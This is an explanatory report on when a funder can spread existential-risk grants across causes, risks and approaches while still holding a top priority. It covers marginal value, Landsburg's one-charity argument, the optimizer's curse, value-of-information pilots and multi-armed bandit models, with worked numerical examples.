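# Hedged and exploratory funding of existential risk reduction: when it is consistent with having a top priority

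## The apparent inconsistency, and the terms needed to judge it

Philanthropic diversification means dividing gifts among several charities instead of giving everything to the one with the highest expected value. This definition roughly follows the reference entry *Philanthropic diversification* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Most funders diversify, usually without objection. The practice draws sharper criticism when a funder has already said which option it thinks is best, as some funders concerned with human extinction have done.

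Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on reducing the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control. Its staff write that the most important approach is research on getting such systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The foundation gives that research $40 million and splits the other $60 million among tests for dangerous abilities, methods of containing an untrustworthy system, work on regulation, and fellowships for young researchers. A critic would say that if the staff believe what they wrote, they have withheld $60 million from the best use they know of.

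A commenter in the online discussion *Should we go all in on existential risk* made the same charge about a small donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. The commenter argued that if someone gives MIRI their first dollar because it does the most good there, their only reason to give the next dollar elsewhere would be that MIRI is no longer the best place for it. The reply was that donors are unsure of their estimates, and that investors who are unsure of their returns spread their money.

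That answer fails for a certain kind of funder. But the charge of inconsistency is also flawed, because "most important" can mean either the approach that does the most good overall or the approach where the next dollar does the most good.

### Value at the margin

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic with no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide totalitarian regime that never fell, even if billions of people lived under it. A war that killed millions but left humanity able to recover would not be one. An *approach* is a distinct way of reducing a given risk, such as a research programme or a policy strategy.

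The *expected value* of a grant is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 90% chance of having no effect has an expected value of 100 lives saved.

*Marginal value* is the good that the next dollar does, as opposed to the average dollar. A laboratory may have made important discoveries with its first $5 million but have nothing better to do with the next $1 million than move to nicer offices, so its marginal value is low even though its average is high. An option has *diminishing returns* when its marginal value falls as it receives more money. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, once funding had reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as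 much money would accomplish only about twice as much. On that guess, if $10 million buys one unit of good, $100 million buys about two. The additional $90 million buys only one unit, so each of those dollars does, on average, about a ninth as much good as each of the first $10 million. He did not think this held everywhere. Returns to cash transfers for poor households, for instance, seemed to him to fall little.

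A funder is *risk-neutral* if it cares only about the expected amount of good, not the spread of possible amounts. Such a funder is indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Many people find this reckless, and Karnofsky thought this was because they were reasoning like investors. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a foundation whose grants all fail suffers no comparable penalty, so it can accept a large chance of failure for a chance of doing a great deal of good. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral.

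*Concentration* means giving the whole budget to the option with the highest expected value at the margin. *Hedging* means also funding options other than the apparent best, so that the result depends less on having picked correctly.

The made-up foundation's staff may think that research on AI goals matters more than anything else in the field and that $40 million covers every good project now available in that area. They contradict themselves only if they believe that the next dollar would still do more good there than in the other four approaches, counting all its effects, and spend it on the others anyway. A public statement that something is a "top priority" seldom shows which of these the staff believe.

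### Why existential risk might come first

The best-known case for ranking existential risk reduction above other aims is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". As *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) recounts, the paper argued that a risk-neutral utilitarian who counts all future welfare should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four." On this argument, most of the loss from extinction is the welfare of all the later generations that would never exist. If the whole future has value V, then cutting the probability of losing it by one in a million is worth V divided by a million. If V is large enough, that is more than any benefit confined to the present.

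Bostrom later expressed the idea as a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule has been criticised, including in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues that some actions could improve the long-term future just as much in other ways.

A funder who fully accepts Maxipok still has to decide how to divide a budget within the field. The rule favours whichever division gives the highest probability of an OK outcome. That might be a single large grant or grants to five approaches, depending on facts about the approaches. Bostrom's argument therefore does not directly support the critic who wants the foundation to concentrate on one approach.

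### Causes, risks and approaches

Funding can be divided at three different levels, and people who argue about "diversification" do not always mean the same one.

At the broadest level, a funder spreads money across causes. Karnofsky's examples were reducing global catastrophic risks, sparing hens from cages and helping the world's poorest people. Comparing these requires a view on how much a chicken's suffering matters relative to a human's, and he doubted that "good accomplished" always has a common unit across such different moral outlooks. A funder with that doubt may have no single ranking of causes, in which case funding several of them would not contradict its priorities.

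One level down, a funder that has settled on existential risk can spread money across different risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics. The grants all share an aim, but work on one risk cannot replace work on another, since humanity has to survive both. Suppose two independent risks each carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the chance of surviving both is 81%. Removing the first raises that chance by nine percentage points, to 90%, and removing the second then raises it by ten, so success against the first makes work on the second slightly more valuable.

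At the narrowest level, a funder spreads money across approaches to a single risk, and the relation often reverses. If one approach fully solves the problem, the money spent on the others turns out to have been unnecessary. The made-up foundation operates at this level. The charge of inconsistency looks strongest here because everyone involved agrees on the goal and disagrees only about the means.

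A priority at one level implies little about priorities at other levels. A foundation that ranks existential risk above all other causes can fund five approaches to AI safety without contradicting that ranking. If it also funds malaria nets, it needs to explain why, and the explanation will have to differ from the one for funding five approaches.

The foundation Karnofsky co-founded has spread its money at all three levels. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving; this report uses the older name for decisions made before then. In its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion.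 Its causes range from lead poisoning to biosecurity, and within AI it has supported work on alignment (getting systems to pursue the intended goals), control (limiting the damage a system could do if its goals were bad) and governance. It made one substantive change along with the name, turning its programmes into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It still divides its resources among several worldviews, which are sets of basic beliefs about what matters and how to do good.

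### Four reasons for spreading money

Donors who defend spreading their donations often conflate separate reasons. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (Ozy and Scott, 2014), a debate about whether people should give to more than one charity, Scott complained that the case for doing so mixed up "disaster aversion" with "low-hanging fruit". Disaster aversion is a wish for less variance, meaning a narrower spread of possible results. Low-hanging fruit refers to diminishing returns, which arise because the easiest good gets done first. Two further reasons matter for existential risk. Approaches may have independent chances of success, and a funder may learn from its grants.

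The comparison with investors is based on reducing variance, an argument donation advisers still use. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026), Jack Lewars warned donors against making a handful of risky grants. Using a figure from venture capital, he assumed that about 4% of such grants become big successes, which would give a donor who makes five of them an 82% chance of having none. Fifty independent grants, each a tenth of the size, would reduce that chance to about 13%. But if a grant a tenth the size does a tenth as much good when it succeeds, the expected good is the same, because five full-size grants yield 0.2 successes on average and fifty small ones yield two successes a tenth as valuable.

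The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the point in general form. In Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, a donor has $200 for two charities, A and B, and each $100 does either one unit of good or two. Let p be the probability that A is the better kind of charity, the kind that does two units, and q the same probability for B. The expected good is then:

- everything to A: 2 + 2p
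- everything to B: 2 + 2q
- half to each: 2 + p + q

The third figure is the average of the other two, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Uncertainty about A and B doesn't change this, because p and q already account for it. A risk-neutral donor who splits the money gets a narrower range of results but, unless p equals q, does less expected good than by giving it all to the option with the higher figure.

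Buchak thinks donors may reasonably be risk-avoidant, which in her theory means giving better outcomes less weight than their probabilities would. Such donors can have good reason to split their donations. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) had argued, against Buchak's earlier work, that people choosing on behalf of others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

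That dispute may matter less for existential risk than it seems. If the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, Buchak's formula replaces the probability of avoiding catastrophe with a smaller weight. As long as that weight rises with the probability, the cautious funder and the neutral one both rank options by how likely they make survival. A wish for less variance could still change the ranking if the funder cared about the spread in its own contribution rather than the outcome for the world. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, imagine a donor considering two charities, each with a 50% chance of doing no net good. Splitting his gift cuts the chance that he personally achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. They argue that a preference for lowering this chance conflicts with pure benevolence, because it can lead him to choose actions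 that are worse for the world.

Variance can still matter indirectly. Lewars thinks most major donors would quit within a year if they took the same risks with their grants as they take with their wealth. A risk-neutral funder can take the loss of those donors' future grants into account without objecting to variance itself.

Acting on the other three reasons can raise expected good, so risk neutrality does not rule them out. Diminishing returns apply when the favoured approach has used up its best opportunities. A funder gives to its first choice until the next dollar there would do no more good than the next dollar elsewhere, and then funds other approaches. It reaches that point only if its budget is large enough or the recipient is small enough.

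Independent chances of success apply when any one of several approaches would be enough and they need not fail together. Suppose two approaches each have a 30% chance of resting on a sound idea, and half the budget is enough for a sound idea to succeed. Funding both gives a 51% chance that at least one works, compared with 30% for funding either alone. If both depend on the same idea, funding both gives only a 30% chance, which is a case of correlated failure. The example also assumes diminishing returns, since the second half of the budget would add nothing to an approach that already had the first half. If the chance of success rises in proportion to money, independence alone gives no reason to split. Buchak mentions a different case, taken from Snowden, in which one charity diagnoses a disease and another cures it, so a gift to either makes a gift to the other more useful. Paying for both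 is therefore part of a single plan rather than a hedge.

The remaining reason is learning. An *exploratory grant* is one that a funder makes partly or wholly for what it will teach, and the EA Forum entry notes that giving to several charities may make it easier to learn about each of them. Karnofsky describes a related benefit, option value, which is the value of being able to change course later. A foundation that has trained staff in several fields, for example, can expand quickly in whichever one comes to look best. An exploratory grant may do little good directly, and the funder gains from what it learns only if some possible result would change how it spends money later.

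## A small donor choosing one charity

Most individual donors give too little to run into diminishing returns. In *Giving your all*, a Slate column, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that such donors should give everything to one charity. He imagined someone who sends $100 to CARE, an aid organisation that helps hungry children, and $100 to the American Cancer Society the next day. By choosing CARE first, the donor has judged that $100 does more good there. The first gift makes no noticeable difference to world hunger, so the second $100 should also go to CARE unless the donor now thinks the first choice was a mistake.

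Landsburg expected donors to reply that they don't know enough to be sure which charity is better. He answered that they had already made their best guess when they chose the first charity, and that guess should still hold when they write the second cheque. Investors are in a different position, he explained, because buying Microsoft shares goes a long way towards giving a small portfolio some technology stocks, so the investor can move on to another gap. A gift to CARE does almost nothing to end child hunger, because for every child it feeds there is another just as hungry.

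Landsburg offered a test for anyone unconvinced that a small donor should choose one charity. If a friend says she is about to give $100 to CARE, few people would respond that they can now skip CARE and give to the cancer society instead. But her $100 buys exactly what theirs does, so if CARE is still the top priority after her gift, it must still be the top priority after theirs. Landsburg concluded that people who spread small gifts do it mostly for the satisfaction of supporting many causes. A passage on the economics website Econlib (2008) allows one exception, for someone both extremely wealthy and extremely generous, whose gifts might turn the most important cause into the second most important.

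### The proof and its assumptions

Suppose n charities have budgets x₁ to xₙ, and let U be the total good they do with that money. A donor with C dollars adds d₁ to the first budget, d₂ to the second and so on, with the additions summing to C. If the additions are small, U is close to a straight line over the range that the donor can affect:

U(x₁ + d₁, …, xₙ + dₙ) ≈ U(x₁, …, xₙ) + s₁d₁ + … + sₙdₙ

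Here s₁ is the slope for the first charity, or its marginal value. The donor can't change the first term on the right. Moving a dollar from a charity with a gentler slope to the one with the steepest slope always increases the rest of the sum. C dollars can therefore add at most C times the steepest slope, and the donor achieves this by giving everything to the charity with that slope.

This works only if the gift is too small to change the slopes. A gift of $1,000 is small enough for an organisation that spends $500 million a year, but may not be for a student group with a budget of $1,500. Value must also change smoothly with money. *The one charity theorem*, an informal note that gives essentially the same proof, describes two charities that each need a small sum to reach a goal. A donor who can give both sums may do best by splitting, but only if they know where the thresholds are. On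 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, projects get nothing unless they reach their target, but a backer rarely knows what others will pledge. For that backer, another $50 slightly raises the chance of success, so the expected good still changes smoothly with money. Membership fees can be a real exception. If a campaign group's political influence depends on how many members it has, a $20 membership fee adds to that influence in a way that a further $20 donation does not.

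The proof also requires one charity to have the steepest slope, meaning that an extra dollar given to it raises U the most. In an exact tie, every division among the tied charities is equally good, but this hardly ever happens. U depends on how much each charity ends up with, whoever gave it, so the proof does not apply to a donor who wants thank-you letters from ten charities. The proof also takes C, the donor's total giving, as fixed.

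Uncertainty about the charities is not an exception, because U can stand for expected good, which makes the donor's doubts part of each slope.

### Separate risks and rival approaches

A donor to existential risk reduction usually meets the smallness condition, because even $1 million changes the probability of catastrophe very little. For larger sums, it matters whether the recipients work on different risks or on different approaches to the same one.

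Suppose humanity faces n independent risks, and rᵢ is the probability that risk i causes an existential catastrophe. The probability of surviving all of them is:

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

Reducing one risk raises P by the size of the reduction multiplied by the chance of surviving all the others. Progress on the others raises that chance, so reductions in different risks are *complements*.

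For approaches to a single risk, suppose that any one success is enough and that approach i has an independent chance pᵢ of working. The probability that at least one works is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If one successful approach is enough, raising one approach's chance of success helps only in cases where all the others fail. Improving one approach therefore makes improving the others less valuable, so the approaches are *substitutes*.

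Even without diminishing returns, splitting money between risks differs from splitting it between approaches to one risk. Suppose there are two independent risks of 50% each, and a large funder can afford to remove a total of 50 percentage points of risk. Eliminating one risk leaves a 50% chance of survival, while cutting both to 25% leaves 56%. Now suppose the same funder faces one risk and can buy a total of 50 percentage points of success probability across independent approaches. Funding one approach gives a 50% chance that something works, while dividing the money evenly between two gives only 44%. This funder should therefore spread its money across the two risks but concentrate on one approach when it faces a single risk.

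A small donor can ignore both effects. If a gift lowers each of two risks by a thousandth of a percentage point, the extra benefit from combining the two reductions is about a hundred-thousandth of the benefit from either one alone. The donor should still compare how much good an extra dollar would do at each charity and choose one.

### Approaches A and B

Diminishing returns can make it worth funding a second approach to the same risk. Suppose that, with x million dollars of funding, approach A succeeds with probability 0.20(1 − e^(−x/50)) and approach B with probability 0.10(1 − e^(−x/50)). As funding grows, A's chance of success rises toward a limit of 20% and B's toward 10%. Each additional $50 million closes about 63% of the remaining gap to the limit.

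When neither charity has any money, the slope is 0.20/50 = 0.004 per million dollars for A and 0.10/50 = 0.002 for B. A donor with $1 million should therefore choose A, which adds about 0.40 percentage points to the chance of success, compared with 0.20 for B and 0.30 for an even split. The exact figure for A is 0.396, so the straight-line approximation is off by 1%.

A funder with $100 million faces a different choice. The table's last column covers the case in which B works only where A does.

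| Division of $100 million | Chance of success if A and B are independent | Chance of success if B works only where A does |
|---|---|---|
| All to A | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| $67 million to A, $33 million to B | 18.9% | 14.8% |
| $50 million to each | 18.2% | 12.6% |

At the 67/33 split, another dollar would raise A's own chance of success by about as much as it would raise B's. Accounting for the chance that both succeed moves the best split to about 70/30, but the overall chance of success still rounds to 18.9%.

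If B works only where A does, the $33 million spent on B achieves nothing, and the funder loses 2.5 percentage points by withholding it from A. Between these extremes, the 67/33 split beats giving everything to A as long as A also succeeds in fewer than about 48% of the cases where B does. If A and B succeed independently, that figure is 15%. How often two real approaches would succeed in the same cases is an empirical question that funders of AI safety faced in 2025 and 2026.

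The example fits Snowden's view. He accepts that donors maximising expected welfare may have reasons to support several charities in realistically complicated decisions, but he thinks the most persuasive of those reasons apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical individuals. His view limits Landsburg's conclusion but does not contradict it, since Landsburg already assumed that gifts were small.

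Small donors can collectively fund several charities even if each gives to only one. Suppose 100 people with $1 million each give in turn, and each knows what the earlier ones gave. The first 40 or so choose A. After that, some gifts do more good at B, and the total ends up divided about 70/30. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes the same process among global health charities, with money moving to the next-best charity once the best has no room for more. This spread depends on donors knowing about one another's gifts. If all 100 give on the same day without knowing what the others are giving, they may all choose A and end up with 17.3%.

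### Salmon's objections

In *On giving to charity*, a reply to Landsburg, the journalist Felix Salmon attacked the assumption of a fixed budget. He pointed out that money spent on rent or coffee is also money not given to starving children, yet nobody concludes that coffee and starving children are conflicting values. He imagined an earthquake hitting Honduras after he had given his $1,000 for the year to cancer research. With a fixed budget he would give the victims nothing, but with a flexible one he would find another $500 to send them.

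Salmon is right that budgets can grow, but the earthquake doesn't give him a reason to split a gift. It changes the relative value of another dollar to each cause. In January he believed cancer research was the best use of $1,000, and after the earthquake he believes relief is the best use of $500. Each time he gives all the money available to his current first choice. Landsburg's donor, by contrast, had learnt nothing between the two gifts.

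Salmon also wrote that most people find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. If he is right, spreading donations could raise the total given. If the second and third charities do half as much good per dollar as the first, the three gifts do as much good as $100 to the first. Spreading then does more good only if the donor would otherwise have given less than $100 to that charity.

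Experimental evidence suggests that people like to split their gifts. The economist Clair Null had 200 real donors divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities. Most gave to several development charities with similar missions, even when matching funds made a gift to one worth more than a gift to another, and so gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. Null attributed the splitting to "warm glow", the personal satisfaction of giving, for two-thirds of the splitters and to risk aversion about the social benefit for the rest. This supports Salmon's account of how people prefer to give. It doesn't show that they would give less if they had to choose one charity, because donors in the experiment chose only how to divide a gift.

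Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent … a good reason to donate to multiple charities?*, rejected risk aversion for a single altruistic decision. But he thought some risk aversion in the short term might be a reasonable way for someone who gives every year to avoid losing the will to give. Like the three $50 gifts, this is a reason to accept less good per dollar so that more dollars are given, and it doesn't change how the charities rank.

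Salmon's remaining example is harder to answer. He and other listeners give money to public radio, although few of them think it is the most deserving cause. If they all followed Landsburg, the stations would close. Giving What We Can's point about money moving on to the next charity doesn't help much, because Salmon doubts that listeners could ever give enough to starving children to make radio the more deserving cause. He grants that his gift is partly self-serving but still considers it charitable. The example counts against the assumption that a donor ranks every gift by one measure of good. Donors who have set money aside purely to reduce existential risk have already accepted such a measure for that money, so the objection has little force for them.

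### Averaging over models

Other donors appeal to *Bayesian model averaging*, a statistical method that combines the predictions of several models, weighting each by the probability that it is right. Suppose a donor is choosing between a laboratory that studies AI safety and a group that campaigns for regulation, and has two models of how AI will develop. Under the first, which the donor thinks is 60% likely, a given sum does 10 units of good at the laboratory and 9 at the campaign group. Under the second, which the donor thinks is 40% likely, it does 1 unit at the laboratory and 8 at the campaign group.

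Averaging the models' predictions gives the laboratory 6.4 units and the campaign group 8.6, so giving everything to the campaign group is the better choice. Another proposal is to find the best option under each model and then average the allocations, which would send 60% of the money to the laboratory and 40% to the campaign group. That split is worth only 7.28 units, because it is based on how often each option is best and not on how much better it is.

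Averaging the predictions can change the ranking. A donor who relied only on the more probable model would have chosen the laboratory. But averaging gives no reason to split the gift. A small change in the estimates can then redirect all of it, which some people dislike, but this happens only when two options are nearly tied and the choice between them makes little difference in expectation.

The case for splitting is harder to refute when donors refuse to settle on a single expected value. Buchak argues that *ambiguity-aversion*, a dislike of options whose probabilities are themselves uncertain, can be a good reason to divide gifts, just as risk-avoidance can. In her $200 example, each $100 does either one or two units of good. A donor might know that exactly one of the two charities is more effective, but only that the chance of its being the first is between 20% and 80%. Giving everything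 to either charity then has an expected value between 2.4 and 3.6 units. Splitting gives exactly 3, so a donor who judges each option by its lowest expected value will split.

That example assumes there is no uncertainty about the world before the donor gives. With existential risk, the chance of survival is already in dispute. If it is 70% under one model and 90% under another, a small gift won't change which model gives the lower chance. A donor who judges gifts by the worst case will therefore use the first model for every gift, and Landsburg's proof applies again within that model. So ambiguity aversion can change which charity a small donor to existential risk reduction chooses, but it seldom supports choosing two.

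### The optimiser's curse

A donor who has ranked many options has another reason for doubt. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average, because estimates that happen to be too high are more likely to rank first. In their illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

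The option in first place can still be the right choice. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported how the results change as the true values of the three options move apart. When the gap is one standard deviation, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 on average, more than twice the figure first published. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The statistician Andrew Gelman stressed in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the problem is that the estimate is too optimistic, not that the decision is bad.

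A donor who picks the charity with the highest estimate can choose wrongly when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels include large random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets five fewer coins than they would have from the first box.

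In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated the same problem with charities. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Choosing only among the grounded charities saved nearly twice as many lives. The result depends on assuming that speculative charities are no better on average and no more varied in their true effects. If their true effects varied more widely, a high estimate would deserve more trust.

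The correction proposed by Smith and Winkler pulls each estimate towards a prior guess, meaning what the donor would have believed before the analysis. The estimate gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

and the prior guess gets the rest. In the simulation the weight is 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a grounded one.

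The donor with $1 million estimated 0.40 points for A and 0.20 for B. If both estimates deserve a weight of 0.8, they fall to 0.32 and 0.16, and A remains the choice. If A's estimate is speculative and deserves a weight of only 0.2, while B's is grounded and keeps its 0.8, A falls to 0.08 and B to 0.16, so the donor should give everything to B. With a prior guess of zero for both, the ranking changes whenever A's estimate deserves less than half the weight of B's.

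A small donor never does better in expectation by dividing a gift among the top few options than by giving it all to the best one, even though the option ranked first may owe its place to a large error. If the top five options are better on average than the one ranked first, at least one of the other four must be better than that average. The donor should then give everything to whichever option looks best after correcting the estimates for such errors.

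The correction is hard to make in practice because it requires knowing how widely the true effects vary, and nobody observes those effects. When titotal wrote, GiveWell did not adjust explicitly for the curse, but it did multiply its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence for their effect on income came almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Work on existential risk has no comparable trials. A commenter on *The optimizer’s curse and wrong-way reductions* worried that AI safety research might rank above cash transfers partly because estimates of its value are so much less certain. The commenter cited a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that the top-ranked option can be predictably wrong when reliability differs enough between options.

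*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) later used a simulation to estimate the effect on rankings of threats to humanity. Under its assumptions, the probability assigned to the top threat was too high by a median factor of more than 50,000. titotal said the real figure could be orders of magnitude higher or lower, so it is weak evidence about any particular threat. Lowering every existential risk estimate in the same proportion would leave their order unchanged, but it could move malaria nets above work on any of them. The order among the risks, or between approaches A and B, would change only if some estimates deserved a larger discount than others. A donor who can't tell which ones do may gain more from better information than from splitting the gift. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recommends trying out many charity start-ups to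 get such information.

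## A pilot grant that can change the next grant

Better information also costs money, which leaves a funder less for the approach it ranks first. A pilot project on a second-choice approach can still be worth funding, even if the funder is sure its first choice is better today, as long as the result could change a later, larger grant.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, invented information value theory in 1966, according to *The Value of Information in War*, an article on decision analysis. The theory values information by the expected gain from the better decisions it allows. In the article's example, someone is deciding whether to buy an umbrella before a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50, so if an umbrella costs $20, buying one is the better choice. With a perfect forecast,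 the person would buy it only if rain was coming, at an expected cost of $2, so the forecast is worth up to $18. If the shop is closed, the forecast is worth nothing because the person can't act on it.

In symbols, let a stand for an option, s for a result that the funder might see, and U for the good done:

Value of information = E_s[ max_a E(U | a, s) ] − max_a E(U | a)

The first term is the expected good if the funder sees the result and then picks the best option, averaged over all the results it might see. The second term is the expected good if it picks now. Before costs, the difference can't be negative, because the funder could ignore the result. The difference is zero when the same option is best whatever the result.

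### A pilot of approach B

In another example, a funder can back only one of two approaches to a risk. Approach A has a 10% chance of working. Approach B depends on an idea that has a 20% chance of being sound. If the idea is sound, B has a 40% chance of working; otherwise it can't work. B's overall chance is therefore 8%, so without more information the funder should back A.

Suppose the funder can first run a pilot that tests B's idea. The table compares three pilots, ignoring their cost. A true positive is a good result when the idea is sound, and a false positive is a good result when it isn't.

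| Pilot of B | Chance of a good result | B's chance after a good result | B's chance after a bad result | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10% |
| Perfect | 20% | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| 70% true, 20% false positives | 30% | 18.7% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| 70% true, 60% false positives | 62% | 9.0% | 6.3% | 10% |

With the perfect pilot, the funder backs B in the 20% of cases where the idea is sound and A in the rest, so the chance of success is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, six percentage points higher than without the pilot.

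The pilot with 20% false positives has a 30% chance of a good result, made up of 14% from sound ideas (0.2 × 0.7) and 16% from unsound ones (0.8 × 0.2). After a good result, the idea is sound with probability 14/30, or 47%, and B's chance of working rises to 18.7%. The funder then switches to B, but stays with A after a bad result. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 18.7% + 0.7 × 10% = 12.6%, so this pilot adds 2.6 percentage points.

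The last pilot is worth nothing. Depending on its result, the funder raises their estimate of B's chance of working to 9.0% or lowers it to 6.3%. Both figures are below A's 10%, so the money goes to A either way.

### When the pilot pays for itself

Suppose the pilot with 20% false positives costs 5% of the budget and does no direct good, and that the chance of success is proportional to what the funder spends on the approach it backs. If the result arrives before the funder has to choose, the chance of success is 0.95 × 12.6%, or 12.0%. If the result comes too late, the funder backs A with what is left and gets 9.5%, which is worse than skipping the pilot. With probability q of a result in time, the pilot pays if

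0.95 × (10 + 2.6q) > 10

which requires q to be above about 20%. More generally, let v be the chance of success without the pilot, g the value of the information before costs, and k the share of the budget that the pilot takes. The pilot pays when

k < qg / (v + qg)

This holds only if the funder has a later decision that it is still free to make. If it has already promised the other 95% to A, or if its board would never approve a grant to B, then g is zero and no price is low enough to justify the pilot.

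The pilot's result must also be informative enough to change that decision. B overtakes A only if the chance that its idea is sound rises from 20% to more than 25%. A good result raises it that far only if it is more than 4/3 times as likely from a sound idea as from an unsound one. A pilot that gives good results for 70% of sound ideas meets this condition if it gives them for less than 52.5% of unsound ones.

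A pilot needs enough time to produce a result, which q represents. Waiting can also reduce the chance of success of whichever approach the funder then backs. If the result is certain to arrive, the pilot is no longer worthwhile once the delay cuts that chance by more than about 16%. A funder who can't wait might fully fund rival approaches from the start, as the wartime atomic bomb project did, but that costs far more than a pilot.

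Finally, the later money has to be large compared with the pilot. A $1 million pilot whose result is sure to come in time is worth funding only if the total budget is above $4.8 million. If the result has a 50% chance of coming in time, the budget must be above $8.7 million. The later money can come from someone other than the pilot's funder. A donor with $50,000 can have good reason to fund a small study whose published result might redirect a foundation's $10 million.

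When returns diminish, a pilot gives up less value, because the 5% comes out of the last dollars that A would have received, which do the least good. Assuming that value is proportional to funding therefore overstates the loss for a large funder that has nearly met the funding needs of its favourite approach.

### Bandit problems

The example has one pilot and one later decision, but in practice a funder makes grants every year and learns from each. Mathematicians study this as the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about each only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best now is *exploitation*, and playing another to learn about it is *exploration*. The problem probably goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where each patient's treatment also tests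 the drug (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024, *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*).

Gittins found a general solution in the 1970s. It gives each option a number, now called the *Gittins index*, that depends only on that option's own features. The gambler always plays the option with the highest index. The index can be read as the guaranteed return that would be just as attractive as trying the option with the freedom to stop.

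Suppose that each option is either good, in which case it returns R every year, or bad, in which case it returns nothing. Let p be the probability that it is good, r the rate at which the funder discounts the future, and λ the yearly rate at which conclusive news arrives while the funder supports it. For the case where good and bad news arrive equally fast, Lizzeri and colleagues give the index as

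pR × (r + λ) / (r + pλ)

Suppose A is certain to return 10 units of good a year, so its index is 10. B returns 40 units a year with probability 20% and otherwise nothing, so its expected return is 8 units a year. With a discount rate of 10% and an average wait of five years for news (λ = 0.2), B's index is 8 × 0.3/0.14, or about 17. The funder should start with B, although the funder expects A to do more good this year. This holds as long as the average wait is less than 30 years.

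The funder also needs to know when to give up on B. Suppose the only news that can arrive is good news, such as a breakthrough in a research programme. Each year without news then makes it less likely that B is good. After about four years, that chance has dropped from 20% to 10% and B's index has dropped to 10, so the funder should switch to A. The switch can be a permanent mistake. A good B would still have produced no news after four years about 44% of the time, and a funder who learns only from its own grants would never discover that B was good after switching away from it.

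### Paying for reviews instead of projects

Unlike a gambler, a funder can support A and learn about B by paying experts to examine it. Lizzeri and colleagues built their model for such cases. Their decision-maker divides one unit of investment between two projects and has a separate unit of attention, which can go to a project that receives no investment. They cite charitable giving as an application, because donating often reveals little about how much good the charity does.

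In the example with A and B, the funder would back A, have reviewers look for good news about B, and move the money to B if they find any. With the same discount rate and speed of news as before, this approach is worth 14 units a year on average after discounting. A funder who has to support B to learn about it gets about 11.6, and one who backs A and never looks at B gets 10.

The separation also raises the standard that B must meet to get a grant. If learning about B requires funding it, the funder should fund it whenever B has more than a 10% chance of being good. If reviewers can learn just as fast without a grant, B should get one only when that chance exceeds 25%, the point at which its expected return matches A's. The value of learning is therefore a weaker reason to spread grants than it first seems. Before defending an exploratory grant to its second choice, a funder should check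 whether it could have learned the same thing from a review.

Reviewers can also study the favourite, A. Suppose A has a 50% chance of returning 20 units a year, so its expected return is still 10. Studying A helps if the news is bad, because the funder can then switch to B, which has an expected return of 8. This makes studying A worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. Studying B helps if the news is good, and is worth 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6. If news about either project, good or bad, arrives equally fast, the funder should back A and study B. It should study A first only if news about A arrives more than one and a half times as fast as news about B. A Gittins-style index cannot give this answer, because the value of studying one project depends on the other.

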